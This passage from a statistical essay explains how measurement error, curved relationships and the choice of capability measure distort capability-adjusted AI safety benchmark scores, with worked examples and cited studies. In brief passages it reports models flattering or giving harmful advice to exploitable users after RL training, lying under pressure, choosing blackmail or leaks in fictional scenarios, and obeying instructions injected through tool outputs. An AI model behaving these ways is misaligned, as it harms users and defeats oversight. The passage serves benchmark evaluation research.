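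This is 0.128/0.488 = 0.26 with a reliability of 0.8, and 0.32/0.68 = 0.47 with a reliability of 0.5. *Accounting for Expected Adjusted Effect* (Sorjonen, Melin and Ingre, 2020) gives the general formula, which comes from a 1965 paper by the psychologist Daniel Kahneman.

The adjusted safety scores also remain correlated with true capability. If all the variables are standardized, the residual of $X$ is $X - 0.8\sqrt{\rho}\,Z$. Its covariance with $C$ is $0.8 - 0.8\rho$ and its variance is $1 - 0.64\rho$, so the correlation is

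$$\frac{0.8(1-\rho)}{\sqrt{1-0.64\rho}}.$$

That gives 0.16/0.70 = 0.23 for a reliability of 0.8, and 0.40/0.82 = 0.49 for a reliability of 0.5.

| Reliability of the covariate | Partial correlation between the safety scores | Correlation of an adjusted score with true capability |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0 | 0 |
| 0.95 | 0.08 | 0.06 |
| 0.9 | 0.15 | 0.12 |
| 0.8 | 0.26 | 0.23 |
| 0.5 | 0.47 | 0.49 |
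| 0 (no adjustment) | 0.64 | 0.80 |

This is a strong argument for pooling benchmarks. If capability is what Ren and colleagues' twelve benchmarks share, the reliability is about 0.68 for a single benchmark and 0.96 for the average of all twelve. In the example, the false correlation would be 0.37 with the single benchmark and 0.07 with the average.

A noisy covariate can reverse the sign of a relationship. Suppose the two kinds of safety trade off, with a partial correlation of −0.2 given true capability. Their ordinary correlation is then 0.64 − 0.36 × 0.2 = 0.568, and adjusting for a covariate with a reliability of 0.8 gives (0.568 − 0.512)/0.488 = +0.11, so the trade-off looks like a weak positive relationship. Brunner and Austin (2009), in *Inflation of Type I error rate in multiple regression*, found the same reversal in simulations with 500 observations and a covariate reliability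 of 0.5, where regression often produced a significant positive estimate although the true effect was negative.

### Which models benefit

Suppose that a safety score depends on capability and safety work, $s = a + bC + u$, and that the covariate is $z = C + e$, where $e$ is random error. If capability is measured from its average, the fitted slope is $b\rho$ instead of $b$, and the residual is

$$s - (a + b\rho z) = b(1-\rho)\,C - b\rho\,e + u.$$

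The first term is the part of the capability effect that the adjustment does not remove. With $b = 0.9$ and a reliability of 0.8, a model with 10 extra points of capability gets 0.9 × 0.2 × 10 = 1.8 extra points of adjusted safety without any safety work. On a benchmark where scores fall as capability rises, the less capable model gets the advantage instead.

The second term penalizes luck on the capability test, much as leaked exam questions lower a model's adjusted score.

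A test's reliability can differ between sets of models. In an earlier example, halving the spread of capability among the models lowered the correlation between benchmarks from 0.8 to 0.5. It also lowers each benchmark's reliability from 0.8 to 0.5, so the share of the capability effect left in the residuals rises from 20% to 50%. Because that share grows 2.5 times while capability differences only halve, a typical difference leaves a slightly larger effect in the residuals than before. A covariate that works well for models of all sizes may therefore work badly for comparing frontier models.

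Brunner and Austin describe a case where this kind of error affected a political debate. Early analyses of Head Start, an American preschool program, controlled for socioeconomic status and still found that children in its summer-only version did worse on an educational test than children who hadn't attended, which suggested that the program did harm. Critics replied that the measure of socioeconomic status contained error, so the adjustment couldn't fully account for differences between the groups. Later analyses that allowed for the error ruled out a harmful effect. A developer whose models are less capable than its rivals' could get an unfairly poor safety verdict in the same way.

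The ordinary residual correctly shows whether a model is safer than others with the same exam score, but it is a mistake to treat models with the same exam score as equally capable.

### More data makes false findings more likely

*Statistically Controlling for Confounding Constructs Is Harder than You Think* (Westfall and Yarkoni, 2016) argues that researchers routinely make the mistake of drawing conclusions about underlying qualities from tests of whether one measurement predicts an outcome after controlling for another.

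Their example uses simulated data for 120 summer days. Swimming pool deaths and ice cream sales both rise with temperature, and the two correlate at 0.49. Controlling for recorded temperature reduces the correlation to −0.02. But if the analyst instead controls for people's ratings of how hot it felt, which have a reliability of 0.4, the partial correlation is 0.33 and statistically significant. Ice cream sales then seem to predict deaths beyond the effect of heat. This false result appeared in 92% of 10,000 repetitions.

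A significance test at the usual 5% level should give a false positive in only 5% of cases where no real relationship exists. Westfall and Yarkoni calculated the actual rate for several typical studies, assuming the predictor and the covariate were equally reliable. With 30 observations, the rate was 7% at a reliability of 0.8 and 12% at a reliability of 0.4. With 30,000 observations, it rose to 25% and 76% respectively, even though they assumed weaker correlations for the larger study. Collecting more data doesn't remove the bias, and it makes a false positive more likely.

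False positives are usually most common when reliability is between 0.3 and 0.7. Very unreliable measures hide every relationship, including false ones, and very reliable measures let the regression attribute the effect to the right variable.

Even high reliability isn't always enough. Brunner and Austin simulated 75 million data sets. In one group, both measures had a reliability of 0.9, true scores on the covariate explained three quarters of the variance in the outcome, and the correlation between the two predictors was the strongest in the study. The false-positive rate was 34% with 50 observations and 94% with 250. When the covariate explained only a quarter of the variance, the rate with 50 observations was 9%.

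A typical safety study covers 20 to 40 models, so it is less likely than a larger one to report a false relationship as significant. But its estimate is just as biased. In another calculation by Westfall and Yarkoni, with 100 observations, reliabilities of 0.4 and strong confounding, the true partial correlation was 0.01 and the average estimate was 0.22.

### Repeatable tests that measure the wrong thing

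Random error, such as lucky guesses and randomness in how a model generates text, changes from one run to the next. *Statistical Assumptions of Substantive Analyses Across the General Linear Model* explains that systematic error affects a score the same way every time, for reasons unrelated to the quality the test is supposed to measure. Averaging repeated runs reduces random error but not systematic error.

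Suppose that an exam measures knowledge perfectly, so a model gets exactly the same score every time. The safety benchmark, however, depends equally on knowledge and tool use, which both have a variance of 1 and correlate at 0.6 with each other. The squared correlation between the exam and the sum of the two skills is

$$\frac{(1+0.6)^2}{1 \times (1 + 1 + 2 \times 0.6)} = \frac{2.56}{3.2} = 0.8.$$

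Although this exam has no measurement error, its reliability as a measure of the relevant capability is only 0.8. Two safety scores that each correlate at 0.8 with the sum of the skills, and have nothing else in common, would still have a partial correlation of 0.26 after adjustment for the exam score. An analyst who ran the exam twice and got identical scores might wrongly conclude that it was a perfect covariate.

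A test can therefore be highly repeatable and still leave skill at planning or tool use in the residuals. Writing about benchmarks in general, Kearns makes the related point that users care whether a system can do mathematics, not how well it does on one particular mathematics test.

Even a score's repeatability is often unknown. According to *Hidden Measurement Error in LLM Pipelines Distorts Annotation, Evaluation, and Benchmarking* (2026), benchmark scores depend on the wording of the prompt and on the model that grades the answers, but researchers seldom measure how much. Chatbot Arena's published margins of error cover only the sampling of items, so a reliability estimate based on such margins is likely to be too high.

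### Straight lines, curves and ranks

An adjustment can fail to remove all of capability's effect even when the covariate has no error, if the regression has the wrong shape. Suppose five models have capability scores of 40, 50, 60, 70 and 80, and safety scores of 40, 57, 70, 79 and 84, which depend only on capability but level off at the top. The best-fitting straight line has a slope of 1.1 and predicts safety scores of 44, 55, 66, 77 and 88, leaving residuals of −4, +2, +4, +2 and −4.

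The three middle models look safer than expected and the other two look less safe than expected, although no developer did better safety work than another. If a second safety benchmark levels off in the same way, the two sets of residuals will correlate perfectly. Adding the square of capability to the regression, or replacing all the scores with ranks, would make every residual zero.

Tieman and Markou (2026), in *Inferred Generative-Process Diversity Predicts Correlated Failure Across Language Models*, show how much the shape can matter with real data. They compared all 703 pairs of 38 language models. For each pair, they used text compression to estimate how differently the two models produce their answers, and counted how often both gave the same wrong answer on ten benchmarks. They tested whether pairs that differ more share fewer errors after adjusting for capability, measured by the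 pair's average accuracy and the gap between the two accuracies. They made this adjustment in three ways.

| Adjustment for capability | Average partial correlation | 95% interval | Benchmarks with a negative result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Straight line | −0.077 | −0.188 to +0.034 | 8 of 10 |
| Quadratic curve | −0.140 | −0.246 to −0.035 | 9 of 10 |
| Ranks | −0.148 | −0.245 to −0.050 | 9 of 10 |

Only the interval for the straight line includes zero, so an analyst who tried only that might have concluded there was no clear relationship. Tieman and Markou explain that capability has a curved relationship with both variables. After the linear adjustment, squares and products of the capability measures still explained about 30% of the remaining variation in shared errors. On seven of the ten benchmarks, the remaining effect of capability pushed both variables in the same direction, which canceled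 part of the negative correlation. Residual confounding can therefore hide a real relationship as well as create a false one.

The two stronger estimates, from the curve and the ranks, are more believable because they are nearly equal and the straight line demonstrably missed part of the capability effect. However, all three estimates are close, and their intervals overlap a great deal.

Ranks only partly solve the problem because they discard the distances between models. In one simulation, Brunner and Austin controlled for the ranks of an error-free covariate instead of its values, left the outcome unranked, and got 544 false positives in 1,000 tests. They also report that dividing a covariate into groups is worse than ranking it, and that two groups are worse than three. Comparing models within broad tiers such as "frontier" and "small" can therefore leave much of the difference in capability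 unadjusted.

A scatter plot won't always show the true shape of a relationship, because random error in a single covariate tends to make a curve look straighter than it is (Thiébaut, Perperoglou and colleagues, 2026, *Methods for Adjusting for Covariate Measurement Error in Flexible Modeling*). Thiébaut and colleagues designed a blinded comparison of methods that fit a curve and correct for measurement error at the same time. The first round used data sets of 15,000 people, which suggests that these methods can need a lot of data. With 30 models, an analyst can do little more than compare the results from a line, a simple curve and ranks.

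### Correcting for a known reliability

Random error multiplies the fitted slope by the reliability, so an analyst who knows the reliability can correct the slope by dividing by it. This is the simplest form of regression calibration. If the fitted slope is 0.72 and the reliability is 0.8, the corrected slope is 0.9.

In simulation-extrapolation, the analyst adds extra random error to the covariate in several steps, records how the slope shrinks, and extends the trend back to zero error.

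*Sensitivity analysis for random measurement error using regression calibration and simulation-extrapolation* (Nab and Groenwold, 2021) compared the two methods in simulations where the size of the error was known. The median bias was 0.8% for regression calibration and −19% for simulation-extrapolation, which corrected too little. The study concerns error in the variable whose effect one wants to estimate, not in a confounder. But in a regression of safety on a single capability score, capability is that variable, so regression calibration is the better choice here too.

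Regression calibration makes results less certain. In one medical example, a blood pressure reading had a reliability of 0.6. The correction raised its estimated effect from 1.18 to 2.04, but also widened the 95% interval from 0.14–2.23 to 0.22–4.23.

Correcting the slope removes the bias toward stronger or weaker models, but the random error in each model's covariate remains in its residual. This causes a problem when an analyst adjusts two safety scores for the same covariate, because both residuals then contain the same error. In the example with a reliability of 0.8, the corrected residuals would correlate at 0.31, even more than the 0.26 without the correction. The analyst should instead correct the partial correlation formula:

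$$r_{XY\cdot C} = \frac{r_{XY} - r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}/\rho}{\sqrt{(1-r_{XZ}^2/\rho)(1-r_{YZ}^2/\rho)}}.$$

Here $r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}$ is 0.512, and 0.512/0.8 = 0.64, so the numerator is zero, as it should be.

All of these corrections assume random error. For systematic error, *Systematic review of statistical approaches to quantify, or correct for, measurement error*, which covers studies of diet, recommends measuring some participants with a separate reference instrument. An analyst could similarly run expensive agent tasks on some of the models and use the results to calibrate a cheaper exam.

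Correction can also make overcontrol worse. If an arena rating partly measures good conduct, a steeper slope subtracts more of that conduct from the safety score. *When Residualization Helps an Audit* (2026) warns that the residual can be a worse measure than the original score when the quality of interest correlates with what the adjustment removes.

### Several measures and latent-variable models

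If the reliability is unknown, a second measure of capability can take its place. Brunner and Austin recommend measuring each variable twice, preferably with different methods. Suppose that tests $A$ and $B$ both measure capability with independent errors:

$$A = C + e_A, \qquad B = C + e_B, \qquad s = a + bC + u.$$

The errors don't contribute to the covariances between different measures, so $\text{cov}(A,B) = \text{var}(C)$ and $\text{cov}(B,s) = b\,\text{var}(C)$. Dividing the second by the first gives $b$, the true slope.

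Suppose capability has a variance of 100, each error has a variance of 25, and $b$ is 0.9. An ordinary regression on test $A$ gives a slope of 90/125 = 0.72. A regression on the average of both tests gives 90/112.5 = 0.80, which is closer to $b$ but still too low. The ratio of covariances gives 90/100 = 0.9.

Latent-variable models, also called structural equation models, extend this idea to many tests. They treat capability as an unobserved variable, as a common-factor model does, and estimate its effect on safety in the same calculation. Westfall and Yarkoni tried one on data from 604 people who had taken two personality questionnaires that both measure extraversion. Adding the second questionnaire to a model that already includes the first shouldn't improve predictions of behavior much. Ordinary regression often showed separate contributions from both, but the latent-variable model almost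 never did.

Independent errors are a strong assumption for AI benchmarks. If a developer trained for both tests, or if skill at multiple-choice questions raises both scores, the errors are correlated. With an error covariance of 15, the estimated slope would be 90/115 = 0.78, not much better than the ordinary regression. A coding test and a science exam from different sources are therefore a safer pair than two halves of MMLU, provided that both measure the capability in question.

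The larger obstacle is sample size. For cases with strong confounding, Westfall and Yarkoni simulated how many observations a latent-variable model needs to have an 80% chance of detecting a real relationship.

| Reliability of the covariate | True partial correlation 0.3 | True partial correlation 0.2 | True partial correlation 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 80 | 200 | 800 |
| 0.8 | 180 | 400 | 1,600 |
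| 0.4 | 1,200 | 2,300 | Probably tens of thousands |

A study of 30 models is smaller than any cell in the table requires, so it would have a good chance of detecting only a much stronger relationship. For most safety studies, the practical choice is to improve the covariate and report how much the result depends on the covariate's reliability.

### Reporting a range of reliabilities

An analyst who doesn't know the reliability can repeat the correction for several plausible values. Suppose one developer's models average 50 on a capability benchmark and 62 on a safety benchmark, while a second developer's average 80 and 83. A regression on a larger set of models gives a slope of 0.6. The second developer's raw lead is 21 points, and the adjusted lead depends on the assumed reliability.

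| Assumed reliability | Corrected slope | Adjusted lead of the second developer |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 0.60 | +3.0 |
| 0.9 | 0.67 | +1.0 |
| 0.8 | 0.75 | −1.5 |
| 0.7 | 0.86 | −4.7 |

The second developer's models are safer for their capability only if the benchmark's reliability is above 0.6 × 30/21 = 0.86.

Sorjonen and colleagues give a similar threshold for relationships between variables. Let $\beta$ be the end of the 95% interval closest to zero for the adjusted effect of $X$ on $Y$, with both standardized. The covariate then needs a reliability of more than

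$$\frac{r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}{\beta\,(1-r_{XZ}^2) + r_{XZ}\,r_{YZ}}$$

for the effect to be significantly larger than noise in the covariate would produce by itself. If both safety scores correlate at 0.7 with the covariate and the interval starts at 0.15, the requirement is 0.49/(0.15 × 0.51 + 0.49) = 0.86. The formula allows for only one covariate, and Sorjonen and colleagues tested their method only on data generated under its own assumptions.

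The covariate's reliability can't be lower than its squared correlation with the safety score, because the corrected correlation would then exceed 1. Published reliability studies can narrow the range further. *Beyond Mean Score Differences*, a study of home language and test scores in China, used reliabilities of 0.85, 0.90 and 0.95 because earlier work had put the reliability of its word test between about 0.85 and 0.97.

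Few AI benchmarks have estimates like these, so the range should usually be wider. For a safety test of agents, using only the figure of 0.96 for an average of twelve benchmarks would be too optimistic, since none of the twelve measures tool use.

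## Whether verdicts on safety benchmarks change with the measure

Researchers use capability measures to judge whether a safety benchmark mostly tracks capability and which models are safer than their capability predicts. If a benchmark correlates closely with one good capability measure, it will also correlate closely with another, but switching measures can greatly change the ranking of models by residual, the gap between their actual and predicted safety scores. If the correlation is weak, switching hardly changes the ranking, but the correlation can double, vanish or change sign.

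### Capability and compute correlations side by side

Ren and colleagues report a capabilities correlation and a compute correlation for 20 safety scores across chat models. The table shows 13 of the 20 pairs, with every score oriented so that higher means safer.

| Safety benchmark | What it tests | Capabilities correlation | Compute correlation |
|---|---|---|---|
| QuALITY | Questions about long texts | 88.8% | 91.6% |
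| ETHICS | Recognizing common moral judgments | 82.2% | 81.6% |
| ANLI | Drawing inferences from deliberately tricky passages | 81.5% | 86.1% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoiding common misconceptions | 81.2% | 83.1% |
| Discrim-Eval | Equal treatment of groups in decisions | 33.2% | 34.2% |
| CrowS-Pairs | Avoiding stereotypes | 28.5% | 2.8% |
| GCG | Resisting computer-generated attack strings | −28.4% | −9.2% |
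| Human jailbreaks | Resisting jailbreak prompts written by people | −31.4% | −15.2% |
| Ambiguous BBQ | Avoiding bias when the passage gives no answer | −37.3% | −17.5% |
| TAP | Resisting jailbreaks that another model refines | −42.8% | −22.5% |
| MACHIAVELLI | Avoiding harmful conduct in text games | −49.9% | −31.6% |
| Sycophancy | Not repeating the user's opinion | −66.8% | −66.8% |
| WMDP biosecurity | Lacking knowledge useful for biological weapons | −87.5% | −91.1% |

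The capabilities and compute correlations have the same sign in all 20 pairs, and they differ by less than 5 percentage points in 14 of them. In the other six (CrowS-Pairs, ambiguous BBQ, MACHIAVELLI and the three jailbreak sets), they differ by 16 to 26 points, and the compute correlation is always closer to zero. All six have a capabilities correlation between -50% and 50%.

Ren and colleagues' 40% cutoff for a low correlation is a convention, though it is about two standard deviations (of 14.3 points each) below the average correlation among their capability benchmarks. For comparison, they cite a correlation of 81.5% between the math sections of the SAT and ACT, two American college entrance exams.

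They count negative correlations as low because they want to know whether a developer could present a capability gain as a safety gain. With this rule, using compute instead of the capability score changes none of the 20 verdicts, and the same nine scores have correlations above 40% with both measures.

Strong negative correlations also matter when adjusting scores, because they mean that more capable models tend to score lower on safety. If the threshold applies to the size of the correlation regardless of sign, MACHIAVELLI and TAP are above it with the capability score and below it with compute. AdvGLUE++, a set of language questions with adversarial edits, has correlations of 45.8% and 48.5%, so close to the threshold that a slightly different set of models could put it on the other side.

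### Fewer models, and different models

The compute column covers only the 21 of 26 chat models for which Ren and colleagues had a compute figure. Some of the differences in the table may therefore come from the five missing models rather than from compute. Leaving out five models at random would typically shift a weak correlation by about 10 points. These five are probably not a random selection, since Mixtral 8x22B, the most capable chat model in the study, is likely one of them because Mistral didn't publish its token count. Separating the two effects would require recomputing the capabilities correlations on the same 21 models.

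Switching from chat models to base models changes the capabilities correlation much more than switching from the capability score to compute. The correlation for CrowS-Pairs is +28.5% among chat models and −31.6% among base models. For ambiguous BBQ, it is −37.3% among chat models and +30.8% among base models. For human jailbreaks, it drops from −31.4% to −79.2%, presumably because base models have had no safety training to stop the more capable ones from writing harmful text.

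Ren and colleagues write that their analysis generally doesn't change markedly with base models. That is true of benchmarks with strong correlations, such as QuALITY (90.5% for base models) and sycophancy (−65.6%), but not of these three.

### How far a second correlation can differ from the first

Strong correlations agree across measures partly for a mathematical reason. Suppose a safety score $s$ has a correlation of $r_{sc}$ with one covariate $c$, and the two covariates $c$ and $z$ have a correlation of $k$ with each other. The partial correlation between $s$ and $z$ given $c$ has to lie between −1 and +1. Putting those limits into the partial correlation formula and rearranging gives

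$$r_{sc}\,k - \sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-k^2)} \;\le\; r_{sz} \;\le\; r_{sc}\,k + \sqrt{(1-r_{sc}^2)(1-k^2)}.$$

If the two covariates correlate at 0.9 and the safety score correlates at 0.85 with the first, its correlation with the second must be within 0.23 of 0.85 × 0.9 = 0.765, or between about 0.54 and 0.99. If the safety score correlates at only 0.30 with the first covariate, its correlation with the second need only be within 0.42 of 0.27, so it can be anywhere from about −0.15 to 0.69.

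The sign cannot change when $r_{sc}^2 + k^2$ is greater than 1. With $k$ at 0.9, this requires a correlation of at least 0.44 with the first covariate. This value is close to the 40% line by coincidence.

Some capability measures correlate more closely than others. *The Price of Intelligence* (2026), an economics paper on the cost of AI services, compares its own capability scale with several others. The rank correlation is 0.93 with the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) across 504 models, 0.88 with release date across 757 models, and 0.70 with arena ratings across 69 models. Arena ratings therefore leave the most room for a different verdict. When two measures correlate at 0.70, a safety score's correlation is certain to have the same sign with both only if it correlates at more than 0.71 with the first.

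The second correlation is unlikely to reach either end of the range in practice, because the part of the safety score that the first covariate doesn't predict would have to follow the second covariate perfectly. If that part is unrelated to the second covariate, the second correlation is $r_{sc}\,k$.

The CrowS-Pairs results show how the bound can reveal a problem with the data. Ren and colleagues describe the correlation between compute and capability among chat models as similar in strength to that among base models, which is 0.965. If $k$ is 0.965 and the capabilities correlation is 0.285, the compute correlation must be between 0.02 and 0.53. The reported 0.028 is almost at the lower end. If all three correlations held for the same models, compute would predict nearly all the variation in CrowS-Pairs ranks that capability doesn't, which is hard to believe. Either compute and capability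 correlate less closely among the chat models, or the five missing models caused much of the drop from 0.285 to 0.028.

The bound can also give a range for a correlation that a study doesn't report. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025) measures honesty by asking a model under neutral conditions what it believes, then pressuring it to say otherwise. Across 27 models, training compute had a rank correlation of −0.599 with honesty and 0.873 with factual accuracy, which is itself a crude capability measure. The squares of these correlations add up to 1.12, and because that is more than 1, accuracy must also correlate negatively with honesty. The correlation has to be between −0.91 and −0.13. In this set, the more capable models by either measure tended to be less honest under pressure.

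### Why rankings of models behave the other way

A benchmark with a strong capabilities correlation gets a stable verdict as a benchmark, but the verdicts on individual models are fragile. Suppose that a safety score has the same correlation $r$ with each of two covariates, and that the covariates correlate at $k$. The correlation between the two sets of residuals is then

$$1 - \frac{r^2(1-k)}{1-r^2}.$$

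The table uses $k = 0.9$ throughout.

| Safety score's correlation with the first covariate | Possible correlation with the second | Correlation between the two sets of residuals, if both correlations are equal |
|---|---|---|
| 0.30 | −0.15 to 0.69 | 0.99 |
| 0.50 | 0.07 to 0.83 | 0.97 |
| 0.85 | 0.54 to 0.99 | 0.74 |
| 0.95 | 0.72 to 0.99 | 0.07 |

When capability and the safety score correlate at 0.95, capability predicts about 90% of the variance in the safety score. The differences between the two capability measures are then as large as the variation left after adjustment, and the two measures produce rankings of models with almost nothing in common. When the correlation is 0.30, the adjustment subtracts so little that the choice of measure hardly matters.

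On TruthfulQA or QuALITY, analysts can safely conclude that the benchmark tracks capability, but they can much less safely name a model that does better than its capability predicts. This is a problem because the scores that capability dominates are the ones analysts most want to adjust. The problem comes from the benchmark as much as from the capability measure, which supports Ren and colleagues' preference for new benchmarks over correcting scores statistically.

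Closely related capability scales can also produce different verdicts. *Articulation Upper Bounds for Language Models* examined how well one model can convey a concept to another. It plotted success against capability for 1,270 concepts, and classified a concept as "bounded" if its curve leveled off below a threshold and as "rising" if it was still climbing. Switching between two capability scales with a rank correlation of 0.97 changed 30% of the verdicts.

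The verdicts probably change because one scale places the strongest models much closer together than the other does. The same improvement then spans a shorter distance, so a curve that looked flat near the top can look steep. Verdicts about a few strong models, including the residual of a frontier model, are especially sensitive to this.

A verdict that averages over many models can depend much less on the measure. *The Economic Depreciation of Artificial Intelligence Capital* (2026) estimates how fast progress at the frontier reduces demand for existing models. Its own capability index and the ECI also have a rank correlation of 0.97. Across 93 model versions, the estimated rate was 2.27 log points a year with the paper's index and 2.34 with the ECI, a difference of about 3%. The rate was 2.78 in the full sample, which includes versions without an ECI value, so here too dropping models changed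 the result more than changing the measure did.

### Studies that try several measures on the same scores

Few studies keep the outcomes fixed and swap the capability measure. The most thorough example is *AI Revealed Preferences* (Wang, Lobanova and colleagues, 2026), which let 20 models choose between tasks and then made them do the task they chose. It measured preferences, not safety in the strict sense, though some of its measurements bear on safety, such as whether models avoid questions whose honest answer is unwelcome.

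The researchers used the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index as their main capability measure, then recomputed 15 correlations using each of six other measures instead: arena ratings with and without an adjustment for style, the ECI, GPQA, release date and a coding index. The main index had rank correlations of 0.75 to 0.97 with these six. Fourteen of the 15 results kept their sign under all six measures, and the exception was close to zero. The researchers conclude that their findings don't depend on the choice of index.

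That is right about the direction of the results but less accurate about their strength. The table gives rank correlations for four of the 15 outcomes.

| Outcome | Arena | Arena, adjusted for style | ECI | GPQA | Release date | Coding index |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Strength of preferences between questions | 0.62 | 0.65 | 0.69 | 0.76 | 0.51 | 0.50 |
| Strength of preferences between economic sectors | 0.35 | 0.50 | 0.69 | 0.70 | 0.50 | 0.53 |
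| Avoidance of tedious work, reasoning models only | 0.35 | 0.25 | 0.71 | 0.94 | 0.68 | 0.76 |
| Length of free essays | 0.06 | 0.11 | 0.33 | 0.29 | 0.31 | 0.39 |

If one applies Ren and colleagues' 40% line to all 15 outcomes, seven are above it with every capability measure and three are below it with every measure. The verdicts on the other five, a third of the total, would depend on the measure.

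Some of that variation again comes from missing models. The GPQA column covers at most 15 of the 20 models and the ECI column at most 16. For tedium among reasoning models, they cover only six and seven, so the 0.94 is not very reliable.

Eshuijs, Wang and Fokkens (2026) used both parameter count and Ren and colleagues' capability score in *Safety Training Modulates Harmful Misalignment Under On-Policy RL*. They used reinforcement learning to further train 11 chat models with 0.5 to 14 billion parameters, rewarding the models for a simulated user's satisfaction. Half the users were "gameable", meaning they rewarded harmful advice or flattery. The outcome was how much more a model exploited these users than the others. The table gives the rank correlation of this outcome with each of the two measures in three settings.

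| Setting | Parameter count | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy chatbot | −0.84 | −0.63 |
| General advice | +0.81 | +0.90 |
| Political questions | +0.72 | +0.76 |

Both covariates give the same verdict in every setting. Larger and more capable models exploit users less when acting as therapists and more in the other two roles, so the verdict depends far more on the setting than on the covariate.

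The 11 models rank similarly by published size and by capability score, with a rank correlation of about 0.86. Partial correlations can be calculated from these published figures. In the therapy setting, parameter count still has a partial correlation of about −0.75 with exploitation after adjustment for capability. Capability's correlation with exploitation reverses sign after adjustment for parameter count, to about +0.33, though with 11 models that value could easily be chance. Still, these results suggest that the protective effect was associated with size, not with capability as such.

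Another experiment by Eshuijs and colleagues indicates that neither was the cause. Two 7-billion-parameter base models, which had no safety training, exploited therapy users about as much as the smallest chat models did. The researchers conclude that safety training protects the larger chat models. If so, adjusting these scores for parameter count would remove part of the effect of safety training, an error called overcontrol bias.

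Other comparisons had similar results. *Theory-Grounded Evaluation of Human-Like Fallacy Patterns in LLM Reasoning* (2025) tests how often models' wrong conclusions match the fallacies that a theory of human reasoning predicts. This frequency had a statistically significant rank correlation with arena ratings, average scores on the HELM benchmarks and training compute. The rank correlation with compute was 0.489, but the paper describes the linear relationship as unclear, so a linear adjustment could have led to a different conclusion from a rank-based one.

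*Frontier Lag* (2026) audits how academic papers represent the capability of AI. Its main estimates stay positive when arena ratings or the Artificial Analysis index replace the ECI. But another estimate is about 112 rating points with arena ratings and exactly zero with the Artificial Analysis index. Arena ratings covered only 63.7% of the paper's 18,574 cases, and the Artificial Analysis index covered 55%.

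### MMLU against GPQA on agent-safety benchmarks

The audit by Wang and colleagues is the most useful study for anyone choosing between exams. It covers up to 22 models, released in 2024 and 2025 by nine developers, and four benchmarks for AI agents:

- R-Judge asks a model to read records of what an agent did and say whether they are unsafe (21 models).
- InjecAgent tests whether an agent obeys instructions that an attacker has hidden in the output of a tool (22 models).
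- AgentHarm tests whether an agent carries out harmful tasks (19 models).
- AgentDojo also tests resistance to hidden instructions, but only five models completed it.

Eighteen models have scores on the first three. The researchers ran the official code for every benchmark. For their own exam scores, they had each model answer the same 500 MMLU questions without worked examples and all of GPQA Diamond with written reasoning.

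The uniform reruns changed whether MMLU passed a check that the researchers had set before looking at the results. The check required a loading of at least 0.6 on the first principal component of the safety scores and exams. MMLU's loading was 0.74 with the researchers' own measurements but only 0.42 with the developers' figures, which came from different testing methods. The component itself doesn't justify further interpretation, because a parallel analysis based on ranks retained no factors.

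R-Judge allows a direct comparison of the exams because its results can be scored in several ways. The table gives rank correlations across 20 models.

| R-Judge metric | What it rewards | MMLU | GPQA |
|---|---|---|---|
| Specificity | Recognizing harmless records | 0.16 | 0.07 |
| Recall | Recognizing unsafe records | 0.40 | 0.32 |
| Balanced accuracy | Both equally | 0.71 | 0.49 |
| F1 | Finding unsafe records without too many false alarms | 0.76 | 0.62 |

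Every correlation is lower with GPQA than with MMLU, but the order of the metrics is the same with both exams. The largest gap is for balanced accuracy. Leaving out one developer at a time gives correlations of 0.66 to 0.82 with MMLU and 0.42 to 0.67 with GPQA, so the gap doesn't come from a single developer. MMLU predicts about 50% of the variance in balanced-accuracy ranks, and GPQA predicts about 24%. An analyst who adjusted for GPQA alone would leave a good deal of the ability that MMLU measures in the residuals.

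The choice of safety metric matters more than the choice of exam. With MMLU, the correlation between safety and capability ranges from 0.16 to 0.76 depending on how the same answers are scored. F1, the official metric, has the highest correlation with capability and a serious flaw that adjusting for capability cannot fix. Because 52.7% of the records are unsafe, a program that always answers "unsafe" gets an F1 of 2 × 0.527/1.527 = 0.69, which is higher than five of the 21 models' scores.

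### What survives adjustment in the audit

Wang and colleagues also compared the benchmarks with separate tests of conduct, using the average of the two standardized exams as the covariate. Models with higher averages tended to succeed more often at customer-service tasks (correlation +0.60) and to avoid blackmail and leaks somewhat less often in fictional scenarios (−0.44). The average was almost unrelated to resistance to jailbreaks (+0.08).

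The adjusted correlation of +0.72 between AgentHarm and jailbreak resistance was by far the largest, with a 95% interval of +0.17 to +0.97 when developers are resampled. This correlation probably depends little on whether MMLU or GPQA is used for the adjustment. A covariate that correlates at 0.08 with jailbreak ranks predicts less than 1% of their variance, so adjusting for it barely changes them. Adjusting for tool use might change the AgentHarm scores more, because AgentHarm counts a failed attempt as safe.

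The researchers interpret the +0.72 correlation narrowly. Both tests measure compliance with harmful requests, so agreement between them doesn't show that either measures safety in general. Two models had no valid AgentHarm result. When the researchers tried every possible pair of scores for these models, the correlation stayed between +0.46 and +0.78, but its interval could include zero.

The correlation between capability and avoiding blackmail was less stable. When Wang and colleagues added 19 newer models, bringing the panel for this test to 40, the correlation went from −0.44 to −0.16. Among the new models alone, it was +0.07. The 95% interval for the change runs from −0.25 to +0.78, so the newer models may not really differ from the older ones. But an analyst who applied the 40% line to the size of the correlation would have reached opposite verdicts on the two panels, even with the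 same covariate.

Correlations among models from the same developer vary even more. For avoiding blackmail, the correlation is +0.71 among five Anthropic models, +0.59 among eight OpenAI models, −0.90 among five Qwen models and −1.00 among four Mistral models. The average, weighted by number of models, is −0.14. Four models can be ranked in only 24 ways, so a correlation of −1.00 would occur by chance one time in 24.

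Some differences between models are too large for the choice of capability measure to matter. OpenAI's o3-mini, xAI's Grok 4.3 and DeepSeek-V3 have similar exam averages, but their scores for avoiding blackmail and leaks are 0.99, 0.70 and 0.19. Capability predicts so little of this score that the regression line is nearly flat, so adjusting for almost any sensible capability measure would leave the three in the same order.

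Wang and colleagues describe all their analyses as exploratory because they planned the later stages after seeing earlier results. They ran each model only once per test. With 18 models, they had an 80% chance of detecting a correlation only if it was about 0.62 or larger, so their many null results don't rule out real relationships. In a pilot, they also tried a tool-use benchmark as a capability measure, but found that it rewarded models for strictly following a tool-calling syntax.

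### A procedure for reporting

An analyst can show readers how much a verdict depends on the capability measure with a few additional calculations:

1. Choose the covariates and the models before computing any residuals. A reader of the post by adamk and colleagues pointed out that one could lower a benchmark's capabilities correlation artificially by including more models with safety interventions.
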